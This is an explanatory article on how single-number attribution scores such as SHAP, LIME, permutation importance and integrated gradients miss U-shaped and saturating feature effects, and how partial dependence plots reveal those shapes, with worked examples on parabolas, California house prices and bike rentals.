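# Detecting U-shaped, Saturating and Other Non-Linear Feature Effects in Black-Box Models

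## Black-box models, feature effects and their shapes

A predictive model is a function fitted to past data. It takes the values of several inputs, called features, and returns a number, such as a price, a count or the probability of an illness. A feature effect is the way that number changes as one feature changes, and it has a direction, a size and a shape. In a linear regression, each feature has a single weight, which gives its effect. Random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks have thousands or millions of internal parameters, and no single one gives the effect of a feature such as age. Practitioners call these models black boxes. We can still put values in and look at the outputs, and methods that need only this access are called model-agnostic.

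Suppose a model estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack from age, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) and weight. For someone aged 60 with a pressure of 140 and a weight of 80 kilograms, it returns 15%. If the pressure rises to 150 and the other inputs stay the same, it returns 18%, so ten more units of pressure add three percentage points for this person. The next ten might add five points, add one, or lower the estimate, and we can't tell which from these two predictions.

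People accept black-box models because they often predict better. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) attribute this partly to the models' ability to pick up non-linear effects and interactions automatically, whereas an analyst using a classical model has to specify them by hand. They also show that querying a model reveals the effects it has learned, which may not match those in the world. In a simulation where the outcome depended on the square of one feature, they fitted a linear model, a random forest and a support vector machine (which can fit smooth curves). The linear model could only produce straight-line effects, and the random forest's effects were jagged because it had fitted noise. Only the support vector machine came close to the true curves.

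### Whether a feature matters, and how

Three questions about a feature are easy to confuse: whether it matters, in which direction it pushes the prediction, and what shape its effect has.

Measures of feature importance show only whether a feature matters. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) defines importance as a feature's contribution to predictive performance, regardless of the shape or direction of its effect. The best-known measure, permutation importance, shuffles one column of the data, such as blood pressure, so that each person gets somebody else's value, and records how much worse the predictions become. If they become much worse, the model relies on blood pressure, but the measure doesn't show whether the danger is high pressure, low pressure or both.

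A model can use a feature that doesn't improve its predictions. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 noise features unrelated to the outcome. Permutation importance on fresh data correctly rated every feature as irrelevant, since none helped to predict the outcome. A score based on the model's predictions showed that it still used these features.

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on 1,189 heart patients' records and ranked its 11 features by importance. Chest pain type and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram ranked near the top. The researchers warn that such a ranking does not show whether higher values raise or lower the risk, at what values a feature begins to matter, or how features combine.

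### Four shapes and a measure of bending

Most of the effects in the following cases are variants of four shapes. On a straight line, each extra unit of the feature adds the same amount. With diminishing returns, or saturation, each extra unit adds less than the one before, but the direction stays the same. A threshold effect is flat, then jumps, then is flat again. A U-shaped effect falls and then rises, so both extremes give high predictions, and an inverted U does the reverse. Here is one simple formula for each, with its values at three equally spaced points.

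| Shape | Formula | x = 0 | x = 4 | x = 8 | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | x/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Diminishing returns | √x | 0 | 2 | 2.83 | −1.17 |
| Threshold | 0 below x = 6, otherwise 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| U | (x − 4)²/4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The last column measures curvature, which is a change of slope. Between the first two points the effect has one slope, and between the last two it has another. If the slopes are equal, the three points lie on a line. The second difference subtracts the first step from the second:

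[f(x + h) − f(x)] − [f(x) − f(x − h)] = f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)

where h is the spacing. A positive result means the effect bends upwards and a negative one that it bends downwards. Suppose the risk model returns 13%, 15% and 18% at pressures of 130, 140 and 150. The steps are two points and three points, so the second difference is one percentage point: risk is rising, and rising faster.

The second difference depends on the spacing h. For the U in the table, halving h from 4 to 2 cuts the second difference from 8 to 2. Dividing by h² removes this dependence for a parabola (both spacings then give 0.5) and in general approximates the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. The second difference also depends on where it is taken. For the threshold, moving the three points to 4, 8 and 12 changes the result from 4 to −4, and moving them to 8, 12 and 16 makes it zero. Diminishing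 returns and an inverted U both bend downwards, so telling them apart requires looking at the slopes, which shrink but keep their sign in the first case and change sign in the second.

For differentiable models, one can use derivatives directly. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) scores a feature's non-linearity as the average size of its second derivative over a sample of the data, ignoring signs so that upward and downward bends do not cancel. Many neural networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so the whole network consists of linear pieces and its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The method therefore replaces these units with a smooth version during measurement. Tree-based models have a similar problem because their predictions move in steps. A second difference with reasonably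 wide spacing avoids this and needs only three predictions.

Feature effects in trained models rarely match the formulas exactly. In the heart disease model of Padmanabhan and colleagues, average predicted risk rises gently as the feature oldpeak (how far part of the electrocardiogram trace sinks during exercise) increases to 2 millimetres, then rises steeply, and levels off at about 0.7 beyond 3 millimetres. This shape, a soft threshold followed by saturation, appears in their partial dependence plot, which charts a model's average prediction as one feature varies.

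### Interactions and additive models

Each formula in the table has one feature. With two, the effect of one can depend on the value of the other, and this is an interaction. Compare

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₂  and  g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂.

In f, moving x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the output whether x₂ is 0 or 1,000. In g, the same move adds 1 when x₂ is 1 and 10 when x₂ is 10. So x₁ and x₂ interact in g but not in f. The function f is an additive model, meaning a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Its effect for x₁ is still curved, so a model can have curvature or interaction without the other. In the risk model, age and pressure interact if ten more years of age add two points of risk at a pressure of 120 but six points at 160.

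Any prediction function of two features splits into a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction term:

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

With more features there are more terms, one for every subset. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives the count for ten features as 1,024. The chapter also points out that the split is not unique until one adds rules for it. The product x₁ · x₂ looks like pure interaction. Yet if both features are always positive, raising x₁ raises the output whatever x₂ is, and it would be odd to say that x₁ has no effect of its own. The usual rule is that every term must average to zero over the data. If the features are independent, with averages m₁ and m₂, the product then becomes

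x₁x₂ = m₁m₂ + m₂(x₁ − m₁) + m₁(x₂ − m₂) + (x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂)

and x₁ does get a main effect, a straight line whose slope is the average of x₂.

An additive model keeps only the main effects, and people who want to see their shapes like it because each effect can be plotted as a curve. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) uses additive models to look for patterns in DNA and RNA sequences. It fits several kinds of interpretable model to the same data, because an additive model can show how a prediction varies continuously with a feature, while a decision tree shows thresholds and features that matter only in a particular context.

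### Features that move together

Interaction, a property of the model, is easy to confuse with dependence between features, a property of the data. Two features are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are correlated if they tend to rise together, as blood pressure and age do, or if one tends to fall as the other rises. Correlation in the usual sense measures only straight-line relationships. If x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and x₂ is its square, x₁ determines x₂ completely, but their correlation is zero. Molnar and colleagues therefore advise also using at least one measure that detects non-linear dependence.

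Setting age to 20 for every person in a data set, while leaving the other columns as they are, creates some twenty-year-olds with the blood pressure of pensioners. The model still returns predictions for them, based on few or no similar real cases. This problem, called extrapolation, affects permutation importance, partial dependence plots, the most common form of SHAP values, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which vary a feature for one row at a time. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots reduce the problem by making only small changes near real rows.

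### Attribution scores and the Shapley value

An attribution score gives a feature a single number. A local score concerns one prediction, such as how much a patient's blood pressure added to their risk. A global score covers the model's predictions over a whole data set. In a local example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and a patient's is 15%. Age accounts for +2 points, blood pressure for +4 and current medication for −1, which add up to the 5-point difference.

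The method behind those numbers comes from game theory. In his 1953 dissertation, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) explains that each player receives a single payoff, the average of that player's marginal contributions to the groups they might join. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a model, the players are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

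Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 10%. For one patient, the expected prediction is 14% given only the patient's age, 13% given only the blood pressure, and 20% given both. Age adds 4 percentage points if it is considered first and 7 if it is considered second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 5.5 points.

| Order | Credit to age | Credit to blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then pressure | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
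| Pressure, then age | 20 − 13 = 7 | 13 − 10 = 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The two values add up to 10 points, the difference between the average prediction and this patient's. Age alone adds 4 points and pressure alone adds 3. The other 3 points appear only when both are present, and the averaging splits them equally. With p features there are p! orders, over 3.6 million for ten features, so software usually samples them or uses the model's structure.

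Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko brought Shapley values to machine learning in 2010, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, and the idea spread widely after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named it SHAP. A SHAP value is a Shapley value computed for a feature in one prediction. Computing it requires quantities such as the expected prediction given only age, but most models cannot run with inputs missing. The common solution is to fill in the absent features from other rows of the data and average the predictions. This treats the features as independent, so it can extrapolate to impossible patients. The alternative is to use only values that are plausible for a person of that age, but a feature the model never uses can then receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does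 use. Researchers describe the first approach as true to the model and the second as true to the data.

For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If each unit of blood pressure adds 0.3 points of risk and the average pressure is 130, a patient at 140 gets +3 points. Similarly, when absent features are filled in from other rows, the SHAP value in any additive model is the height of the feature's curve at that patient minus the curve's average height. The sign therefore shows whether the curve at that patient is above or below its average. As the chapter *Shapley Values* warns, a positive value does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction.

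A global SHAP score is usually the average of the absolute SHAP values over all rows, since positive and negative values would otherwise largely cancel. On a data set of California house prices, Najafi and colleagues found that this average had a correlation of 0.96 with the average steepness of the model's response to each feature. Both local and global scores give one number per feature, but each shape in the table of formulas took three numbers to sketch, and locating the threshold would take more.

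## A parabola and a saturating curve scored by one number

It is easiest to see what a single number leaves out by scoring a function whose shape we already know. Suppose a model predicts f(x) = x² from one feature, x, which is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The graph is a U, with a value of 1 at both ends, 0 in the middle, and a mean of 1/3. Although x completely determines the prediction, several common scores for it are exactly zero.

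### Scores that cancel to zero

The correlation between x and x² is zero, as noted earlier, because every positive x has a negative twin with the same prediction.

The average marginal effect fails for the same reason. In its most common form, a marginal effect is the slope of the prediction function at one row of the data, and the average marginal effect is the mean of these slopes over all rows. The slope of x² is 2x, which is −1.6 at x = −0.8 and 1.6 at x = 0.8, so the slopes average to zero over the whole range. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) warn in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* that such an average can falsely suggest that a feature has no influence. They propose splitting the data into regions where the effects are similar and averaging within each one. For the parabola, a split at zero gives an average slope of −1 on the left and +1 on the right,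 which is enough to recognise a U.

A single slope can mislead too, because people tend to read it as the change in the prediction for a whole unit of the feature. Scholbeck and colleagues plot a curve on which this reading is wrong by almost as much as the true change. The error can be worse on the parabola. Extending the tangent at −0.8 as far as 0.8 gives a fall of 2.56, from 0.64 to −1.92, but the prediction at 0.8 is 0.64 again. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend the forward marginal effect, f(x + h) − f(x), which is the exact change for a step of size h. With a step of 0.2, it is −0.28 from −0.8, 0.04 from 0 and 0.36 from 0.8. Forward effects also suit decision trees, because a large enough step crosses the jumps between a tree's flat stretches.

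The forward effects still average to zero over all the steps that stay between −1 and 1. Steps that end outside that range make the model extrapolate. When Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a noisy parabola between −5 and 5 and took steps of 1, the effects for rows above 4 became irregular because those steps ended above 5, where the forest had no training data.

### LIME, a straight line fitted nearby

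LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the row in question.
2. Ask the black box for its prediction on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original row and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weights fall.
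4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted predictions. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The original version alters a text by dropping words and an image by greying out patches. For a numeric feature, we can instead make copies of the point with nearby values. Suppose the copies are spread evenly over a window around the point and have equal weight. The best-fitting line to x² on a window from a to b then has slope a + b, so at x = 0.8 a window from 0.6 to 1 gives 1.6, the same as the tangent. Windows of the same width around −0.8 and 0 give −1.6 and 0.

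The slope depends on the width of the window. If the window around 0.8 runs from −0.2 to 1, the slope drops to 0.8. If it covers the whole range, the slope is 0, whichever point we wanted to explain. Scholbeck and colleagues object that a kernel width is much harder to interpret than a step of one year of age, and that LIME can give different explanations on repeated runs because it samples at random. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the prediction, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest showing the user how well the line fits the sampled copies. That check helps at the bottom of the parabola, where the line is flat and explains none of the variation in the window. Without it, the coefficient of 0 looks the same as that of a feature the model ignores.

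### Scores that register the feature and lose the U

With one feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction, here x² − 1/3. It is about 0.307 at both −0.8 and 0.8, and −0.333 at 0. It is zero at x = 0.577, although the curve is rising there with a slope of about 1.15. The SHAP values average to zero over the range, and the global score, the average of their absolute values, is about 0.257.

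A model that predicts 0.513x has a SHAP value of 0.513x, and the average absolute value is again 0.257. The two models have the same global SHAP score even though x affects their predictions differently. Raising x always raises the linear model's prediction, but it lowers the first model's prediction over half the range and raises it over the other half.

Permutation importance does no better. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as a ratio which they call model reliance:

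model reliance = (expected loss when the feature's value comes from another random row) / (expected loss with the true value)

A loss is a measure of prediction error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. Suppose the outcome is x² plus random noise with a variance of 0.1, and the model predicts x². Its average squared error is then 0.1. Scrambling x adds twice the variance of x², or about 0.178, so the loss rises to 0.278 and the reliance is 2.8, which clearly shows that the model uses x. But the reliance is also 2.8 if the outcome is 0.516x plus the same noise and the model predicts 0.516x. This line is almost the same as the matching line for SHAP.

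Here are all the scores for the parabola. The LIME row uses the narrow windows, and the last row gives permutation importance as the rise in squared error.

| Score | x = −0.8 | x = 0 | x = 0.8 | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | | | | 0 |
| Tangent slope | −1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | Average 0 |
| LIME coefficient | −1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | Average 0 |
| Forward marginal effect, step 0.2 | −0.28 | 0.04 | 0.36 | Average 0 |
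| SHAP value | 0.307 | −0.333 | 0.307 | Signed average 0, average size 0.257 |
| Permutation importance | | | | 0.178 |

The correlation and all the signed averages are zero, so an analyst who relied on them would discard the most important feature in the model. The average absolute SHAP value and permutation importance show that the feature matters but not the shape of its effect. The average absolute slope doesn't show the shape either, since it is 1 for both x² and the line f(x) = x.

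The local scores show the U if we look at several of them in order of the feature's value. Slopes of −1.6, 0 and 1.6 indicate a fall, a flat stretch and a rise, and plotting SHAP values against the feature shows the curve. The shape disappears when we look at a single row or average over all rows.

### Five squared features and an R² near zero

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Model independent feature attributions*, built a larger version of this example. They drew 10,000 rows with five independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and computed the response as a weighted sum of their squares:

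Y = 0·X₁² + 2X₂² + 4X₃² + 6X₄² + 8X₅²

The fourth feature, X₄, accounts for 36/120, or 30%, of the variance of Y, because a term's contribution is proportional to its weight squared. The researchers fitted straight lines for Y against X₄ to 100 random samples of 1,000 rows. They estimated R², the share of the variance in Y that the line explains, at 0.0043, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.013.

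They also used Shapley's method to divide R² among the five features, taking the value of a group of features to be the R² of the best linear formula that uses them. The features do not explain Y linearly even when combined, so every group has a value near zero, and the shares miss the dependence as badly as R² does. Averaging over groups cannot fix this, because the fault in this example lies in the R² being divided.

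The researchers therefore kept Shapley's division and replaced R² with measures that pick up any kind of dependence. One is distance correlation, which works with pairs of rows:

1. For every pair of rows, compute the distance between their feature values and the distance between their responses. This gives two square tables.
2. From each entry, subtract its row's average and its column's average, and add the average of the whole table.
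3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products.
4. Divide by the same sum computed for each table with itself (the square root of the product of the two).

The result is a squared distance correlation. If x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and y = x², the ordinary correlation is 0 but the squared distance correlation is about 0.32. In the full population, rather than a sample, distance correlation is zero only when the two variables are independent. The other main measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), uses similarities instead of distances. In the Gaussian version the researchers chose, two rows have a similarity of 1 when they coincide, and it falls towards 0 as they move apart.

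With these payoffs, the Shapley shares reflected the squared relationships that R² had missed. They also handled a case in which neither feature matters alone. Two features were each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the response was 1 only when they differed. Either feature alone is independent of the response, so every pairwise measure was 0, including distance correlation. The Shapley shares of the squared distance correlation were 0.265 for each feature, and SHAP values were also equal for the two. The built-in importance score of XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, was about 1 for one feature and about 0 for the other, although the model predicted perfectly and the two features had identical roles.

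Fryer and colleagues thus solve the problem of the vanishing score, but a share of distance correlation is still one number, and it would not show whether Y rises, falls or does both as X₄ grows. Its size is also hard to interpret, because a feature's share combines distance correlations and is not itself one. In an earlier version of the paper, *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020), they add that distance correlation tends to be larger for linear relationships than for others. A U-shaped feature could therefore rank below an equally influential linear one. They leave a detailed comparison of the possible measures to later work.

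### Blood pressure in a mortality survey

These shares measure dependence in data and don't require a model. One can also compute them for a model's predictions and errors, and compare them with the shares for the true outcomes. If the outcomes depend on a feature more than the predictions do, the model may have missed part of that feature's effect.

Fryer and colleagues tried this on a US health survey that examined 14,407 people aged 25 to 75 and followed them from 1971 to 1992, during which time 4,785 died. They trained an XGBoost model to predict the risk of death from 16 features, using 3,370 people, half of them women. They then divided the dependence among age, systolic blood pressure and physical activity in three test groups: 1,686 men, 3,547 women and a balanced group of 3,372.

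For physical activity, there was no significant mismatch in any group. The predictions depended on age more than the outcomes did. The predictions and outcomes depended on blood pressure to a similar degree among men and in the balanced group, but among women the predictions depended on it significantly less than the outcomes did. The model's errors also depended on blood pressure more for women than in the other two groups. This suggests that the model represents the effect of blood pressure less well for women, even though half of its training data came from them.

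The researchers point to earlier medical studies in which the link between blood pressure and mortality is non-linear and varies with age and sex, so a mismatch of this kind is plausible, but we can't tell from the numbers where it lies. The model's curve for women might be too shallow at high pressures, miss a rise in risk at low ones, or have its lowest point in the wrong place, and each error would need a different fix. The researchers present the analysis as a proof of concept and say that none of them is a medical expert. They also didn't divide the dependence among all the model's features, because computing Shapley values for that many features takes too much computation.

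### Saturation and a gradient of zero

A score can also vanish when an effect never changes direction. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU is the function mentioned earlier that returns zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. For x below 1, f(x) equals x. From x = 1 onwards it stays at 1. The effect has saturated.

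The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2. Here x = 0 is the baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the feature. Since x is the only feature, it must be responsible for the whole rise. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so its slope (the gradient) is 0 there, and methods that score a feature by its gradient, or by the gradient times the feature's value, give x no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a violation of a basic requirement they call sensitivity: if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero score.

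Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient at every point on the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

score = (x − x′) × the average gradient along the straight line from x′ to x

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. In practice, one approximates the average with a limited number of points. Here, four evenly spaced points, at x = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, have gradients of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which give the correct average. For real networks, the researchers report using between 20 and 300 evaluations.

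The integrated gradients scores of all the features sum to the difference between the prediction at the input and the prediction at the baseline, a property called completeness. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score regardless of the curve's shape between those two points. The line f(x) = x/2 rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, like the saturating curve, so it gets the same score of 1. The saturating curve also gets a score of 1 at x = 1 and at x = 5. The four gradients 1, 1, 0 and 0 show where the curve bends, but averaging them loses that information.

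Integrated gradients can miss the parabola altogether. The score it gives x² is x² minus the square of the baseline. An input of 0.8 scores 0.64 with a baseline of 0, but 0 with a baseline of −0.8, because the negative gradients on the falling half of the path cancel the positive ones on the rising half.

With several features, two methods can also split the same correct total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, which stops responding to x₂ once x₂ exceeds x₁. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley's method, which switches the features one at a time from baseline to input, gives each feature half. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and the researchers call the preference for one or the other somewhat subjective. Neither set shows that the output stopped depending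 on x₂ at x₂ = 1.

### The same fault inside language models

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models often score components such as individual neurons or attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text). The exact method, activation patching, replaces one component's activity with its activity on a contrasting text and measures how much the output changes. This is a forward difference, and it requires a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching uses less compute. It multiplies the slope at the current activity by the resulting change in activity, which gives estimates for all components from one backward pass. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes this method as the older gradient-times-input score under a new name, and as equivalent to integrated gradients with a single step.

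It therefore fails in the same place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that the estimate is small wherever the slope is close to zero, however much the component matters. Attention heads are especially prone to this because their weights saturate, and *AtP* (2024) attributes some missed components to this saturation. Adding more steps helps only in part. In *EAP-GP* (2025), Zhang, Dong and colleagues measured the slope for one connection along the path between two activities and found it close to zero in the first and last fifths. An integrated gradient with only five steps takes some of them in these flat stretches.

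The size of the error depends on curvature. For the parabola, a step of δ from x changes the output by 2xδ + δ², while the slope predicts 2xδ, so the error is δ². In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) derive the general result that the main part of the error is half the second derivative times δ². Across 14 combinations of model and task, they found that the average error for the five most influential components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Adding the curvature term raised its rank to 12th.

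Exact measurements can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) report in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors for many components on the same text tend to share a sign. They measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In a model with 9 billion parameters, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

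### When one number is enough

Despite these faults, single scores are often the only practical starting point. A language model can have tens of thousands of components in each layer, and nobody can look at a curve for every one. Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 most important heads in GPT-2 for a task about names. They recommend it for screening, with corrections only for components that a reliability score flags. Genetic data pose a similar problem, and *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties with application to large genotype data* applies Shapley-based scores to them on the grounds that these scores work with any model and can capture non-linear effects. The scores do capture the size of such effects, but they lose the shape.

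Sometimes we only need to know whether a model uses a feature. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on new examples. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The score was enough to expose the problem. A curve would have added nothing, because a word is either present or absent, and a feature with only two values can't have a curved effect.

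Fisher and colleagues asked a similar question about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the model, so they took a large class of models that predict the COMPAS score well and computed the least and the most that any of them relies on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score, and a U-shaped effect of age would not change that conclusion.

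One number fully describes a straight-line effect in an additive model. If f = 3 + 0.5x₁ − 2x₂, raising x₁ by any amount changes the prediction by 0.5 times that amount, whatever the starting point or the value of x₂. Scholbeck and colleagues call such coefficients the ideal form of an interpretable feature effect. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove that for linear functions the default version of LIME, given enough samples, returns scores proportional to the true coefficients and ignores features that the function doesn't use. For models such as decision trees, which predict a constant within each region of the data, they find that LIME can produce misleading artifacts. An analyst with a black box doesn't know in advance which case applies and can't tell from the LIME coefficient alone, because LIME fits a straight line whether or not the model is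 linear.

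## House prices and bicycle rentals in partial dependence plots

To see a U or a plateau, we need the model's predictions at several values of the feature. We can plot them directly if the model has one input, but with more inputs, each combination of the other features' values gives its own curve. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average of these curves. Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001) introduced PDPs along with gradient boosting.

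### Averaging over the other features

Let x be the feature of interest and z all the others. The partial dependence at x is the expected prediction when x is fixed and z varies as it does in the population:

PD(x) = E[f(x, Z)]

Nobody knows the population exactly, so Friedman estimates the expectation with an average over the n rows of the training data:

PD(x) ≈ [f(x, z₁) + f(x, z₂) + … + f(x, zₙ)] / n

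Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, which presents a package for the R programming language, gives the algorithm:

1. Choose a grid of values for x.
2. Copy the data and overwrite x in every row with the first grid value, leaving the other columns alone.
3. Compute the model's prediction for each row and average the predictions.
4. Do the same for the remaining grid values, and plot the averages against the grid.

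This example uses f(x, z) = x² + z, three rows with z = 0, 1 and 2, and the grid −1, 0, 1 for x. The rows' own x values don't matter because step 2 overwrites them.

| Grid value of x | Row with z = 0 | Row with z = 1 | Row with z = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The averages 2, 1, 2 form a U. Their second difference is 2 − 2·1 + 2 = 2, the same as for x² alone, because z only raises the curve by its average of 1. Friedman points out that partial dependence always recovers the shape of an additive effect, up to a constant. If the model multiplies a function of x by a function of z, partial dependence also recovers the function of x, up to a constant factor. For f = x²·z, the same rows give 1, 0, 1. With other interactions, curves that run in opposite directions can average out to a flat line.

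A simpler method is to group the rows by their actual value of x and average the predictions in each group. But as with SHAP values that are true to the data, a feature the model ignores can seem to matter because it is correlated with one the model uses. The PDP avoids this because each row keeps its other feature values at every grid point, but the model then has to extrapolate when features are correlated.

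### California house prices

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) use partial dependence plots to study house prices in *Boosting and Additive Trees*, a chapter of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. Each row describes a California neighbourhood in the 1990 census, and the outcome is its median house value. The eight features include median income, average house age, average number of rooms, average occupancy (people per household), longitude and latitude. The chapter gives the number of neighbourhoods as 20,460, which looks like a slip, since the documentation of skops, a Python library, lists 20,640.

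The model consists of 800 small trees fitted to 80% of the data. On the other 20%, its average error was about $31,000, compared with $89,000 for predicting the same median value everywhere. Median income was the most important feature, and longitude, latitude and occupancy each had about half its importance. The chapter plots the partial dependence for four features:

- **Income:** house value rises with income throughout, almost in a straight line where most of the data lie.
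- **Occupancy:** house value falls as households get larger. The drop is steep at low occupancy and then levels off, so the effect saturates.
- **Rooms:** the curve is a U with its lowest point at about three rooms per household, and house value rises on both sides of it.
- **House age:** the curve is nearly flat, although house age ranks above rooms in importance.

We shouldn't put much weight on the left arm of the U for rooms. Three rooms is close to the left edge of the plot, where the axis labels start at 4, and according to the chapter, the curves are less certain near the edges because there are fewer data there. The rise from three rooms upwards is based on more data.

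Friedman's 2001 paper has a better-supported inverted U. Its model predicts income from 13 other answers, using 9,409 questionnaires that shopping mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area filled out in the 1980s. The curve for age rises to a peak at 45 to 54 years and then falls. Friedman used trees with a single split each, which cannot represent interactions, so the curve shows everything that age contributes to a prediction. Larger trees, which allow interactions, barely reduced the error.

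### Bicycle rentals in Washington

The second data set, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013), has hourly and daily counts of bikes rented from Capital Bikeshare in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012, along with the season, type of day, weather, temperature, humidity and wind speed. The original files rescale some of these variables. In the hourly file, temperature runs from 0 at −8 °C to 1 at 39 °C, so 20 °C appears as about 0.6.

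Christoph Molnar uses the daily rental counts throughout the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. According to its chapter *Data and Models*, 728 days remain after cleaning, and one of the features is the number of rentals two days earlier. Molnar trained a random forest, which can fit non-linear effects, on two thirds of the days. On the remaining third, its root mean squared error (an average that gives large errors extra weight) was 881 bikes, about 7% lower than the 948 for a linear regression.

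In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, another chapter of the book, the forest's predicted rentals rise with temperature up to 20 °C, flatten, and drop slightly around 30 °C. They fall as humidity rises above about 60%. They also fall as the wind gets stronger, except between 25 and 35 km/h, where the curve is flat. Molnar would expect a further fall there and attributes the flat stretch to a lack of windy days in the training data. The slight drop around 30 °C may be unreliable for the same reason if few days were that hot. Without that drop, the temperature effect simply saturates.

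scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots*, part of the documentation of a widely used Python library, takes every fifth row of the hourly data instead. It trains on 1,729 hours from the first year and tests on 1,747 from the second. A neural network and a set of boosted trees predict about equally well (R² of 0.61 and 0.62). The developers make a point of checking this first, because there is little use in explaining the effects in a model that predicts badly. For both models, rentals rise with temperature and fall with humidity and wind speed, and the network's curves are much smoother than the trees'. The effect of the hour has two peaks, around 7 am and 6 pm.

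The developers describe the average temperature curve as rising, with no plateau at 20 °C. The two sets of models differ in several ways that could explain this. For example, Molnar's forest also uses the number of rentals from two days earlier, which has a correlation of 0.60 with temperature. Its PDP for temperature leaves that column unchanged, so the curve misses any part of the weather's effect that the forest picks up through earlier rentals.

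### Reading the axes

The vertical axis is in the units of the prediction, such as bikes per day, and the distance between the curve's lowest and highest points is the size of the average effect. Some plots subtract the average prediction, so zero means average, not zero bikes. A weak effect on a stretched axis can look as large as a strong one, so it's important to check whether neighbouring plots share a scale. The four California plots share a scale, and Friedman warns readers in his 2001 captions where the scales differ.

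A flat PDP suggests that the feature is unimportant. Molnar describes an importance score that Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy based on this idea in 2018, the standard deviation of the curve's heights. A U-shaped curve with heights 2, 1 and 2 scores 0.58, but the score doesn't show the U shape, and neither does the average absolute SHAP value. The score also gives a feature value that occurs once as much weight as one that occurs a thousand times.

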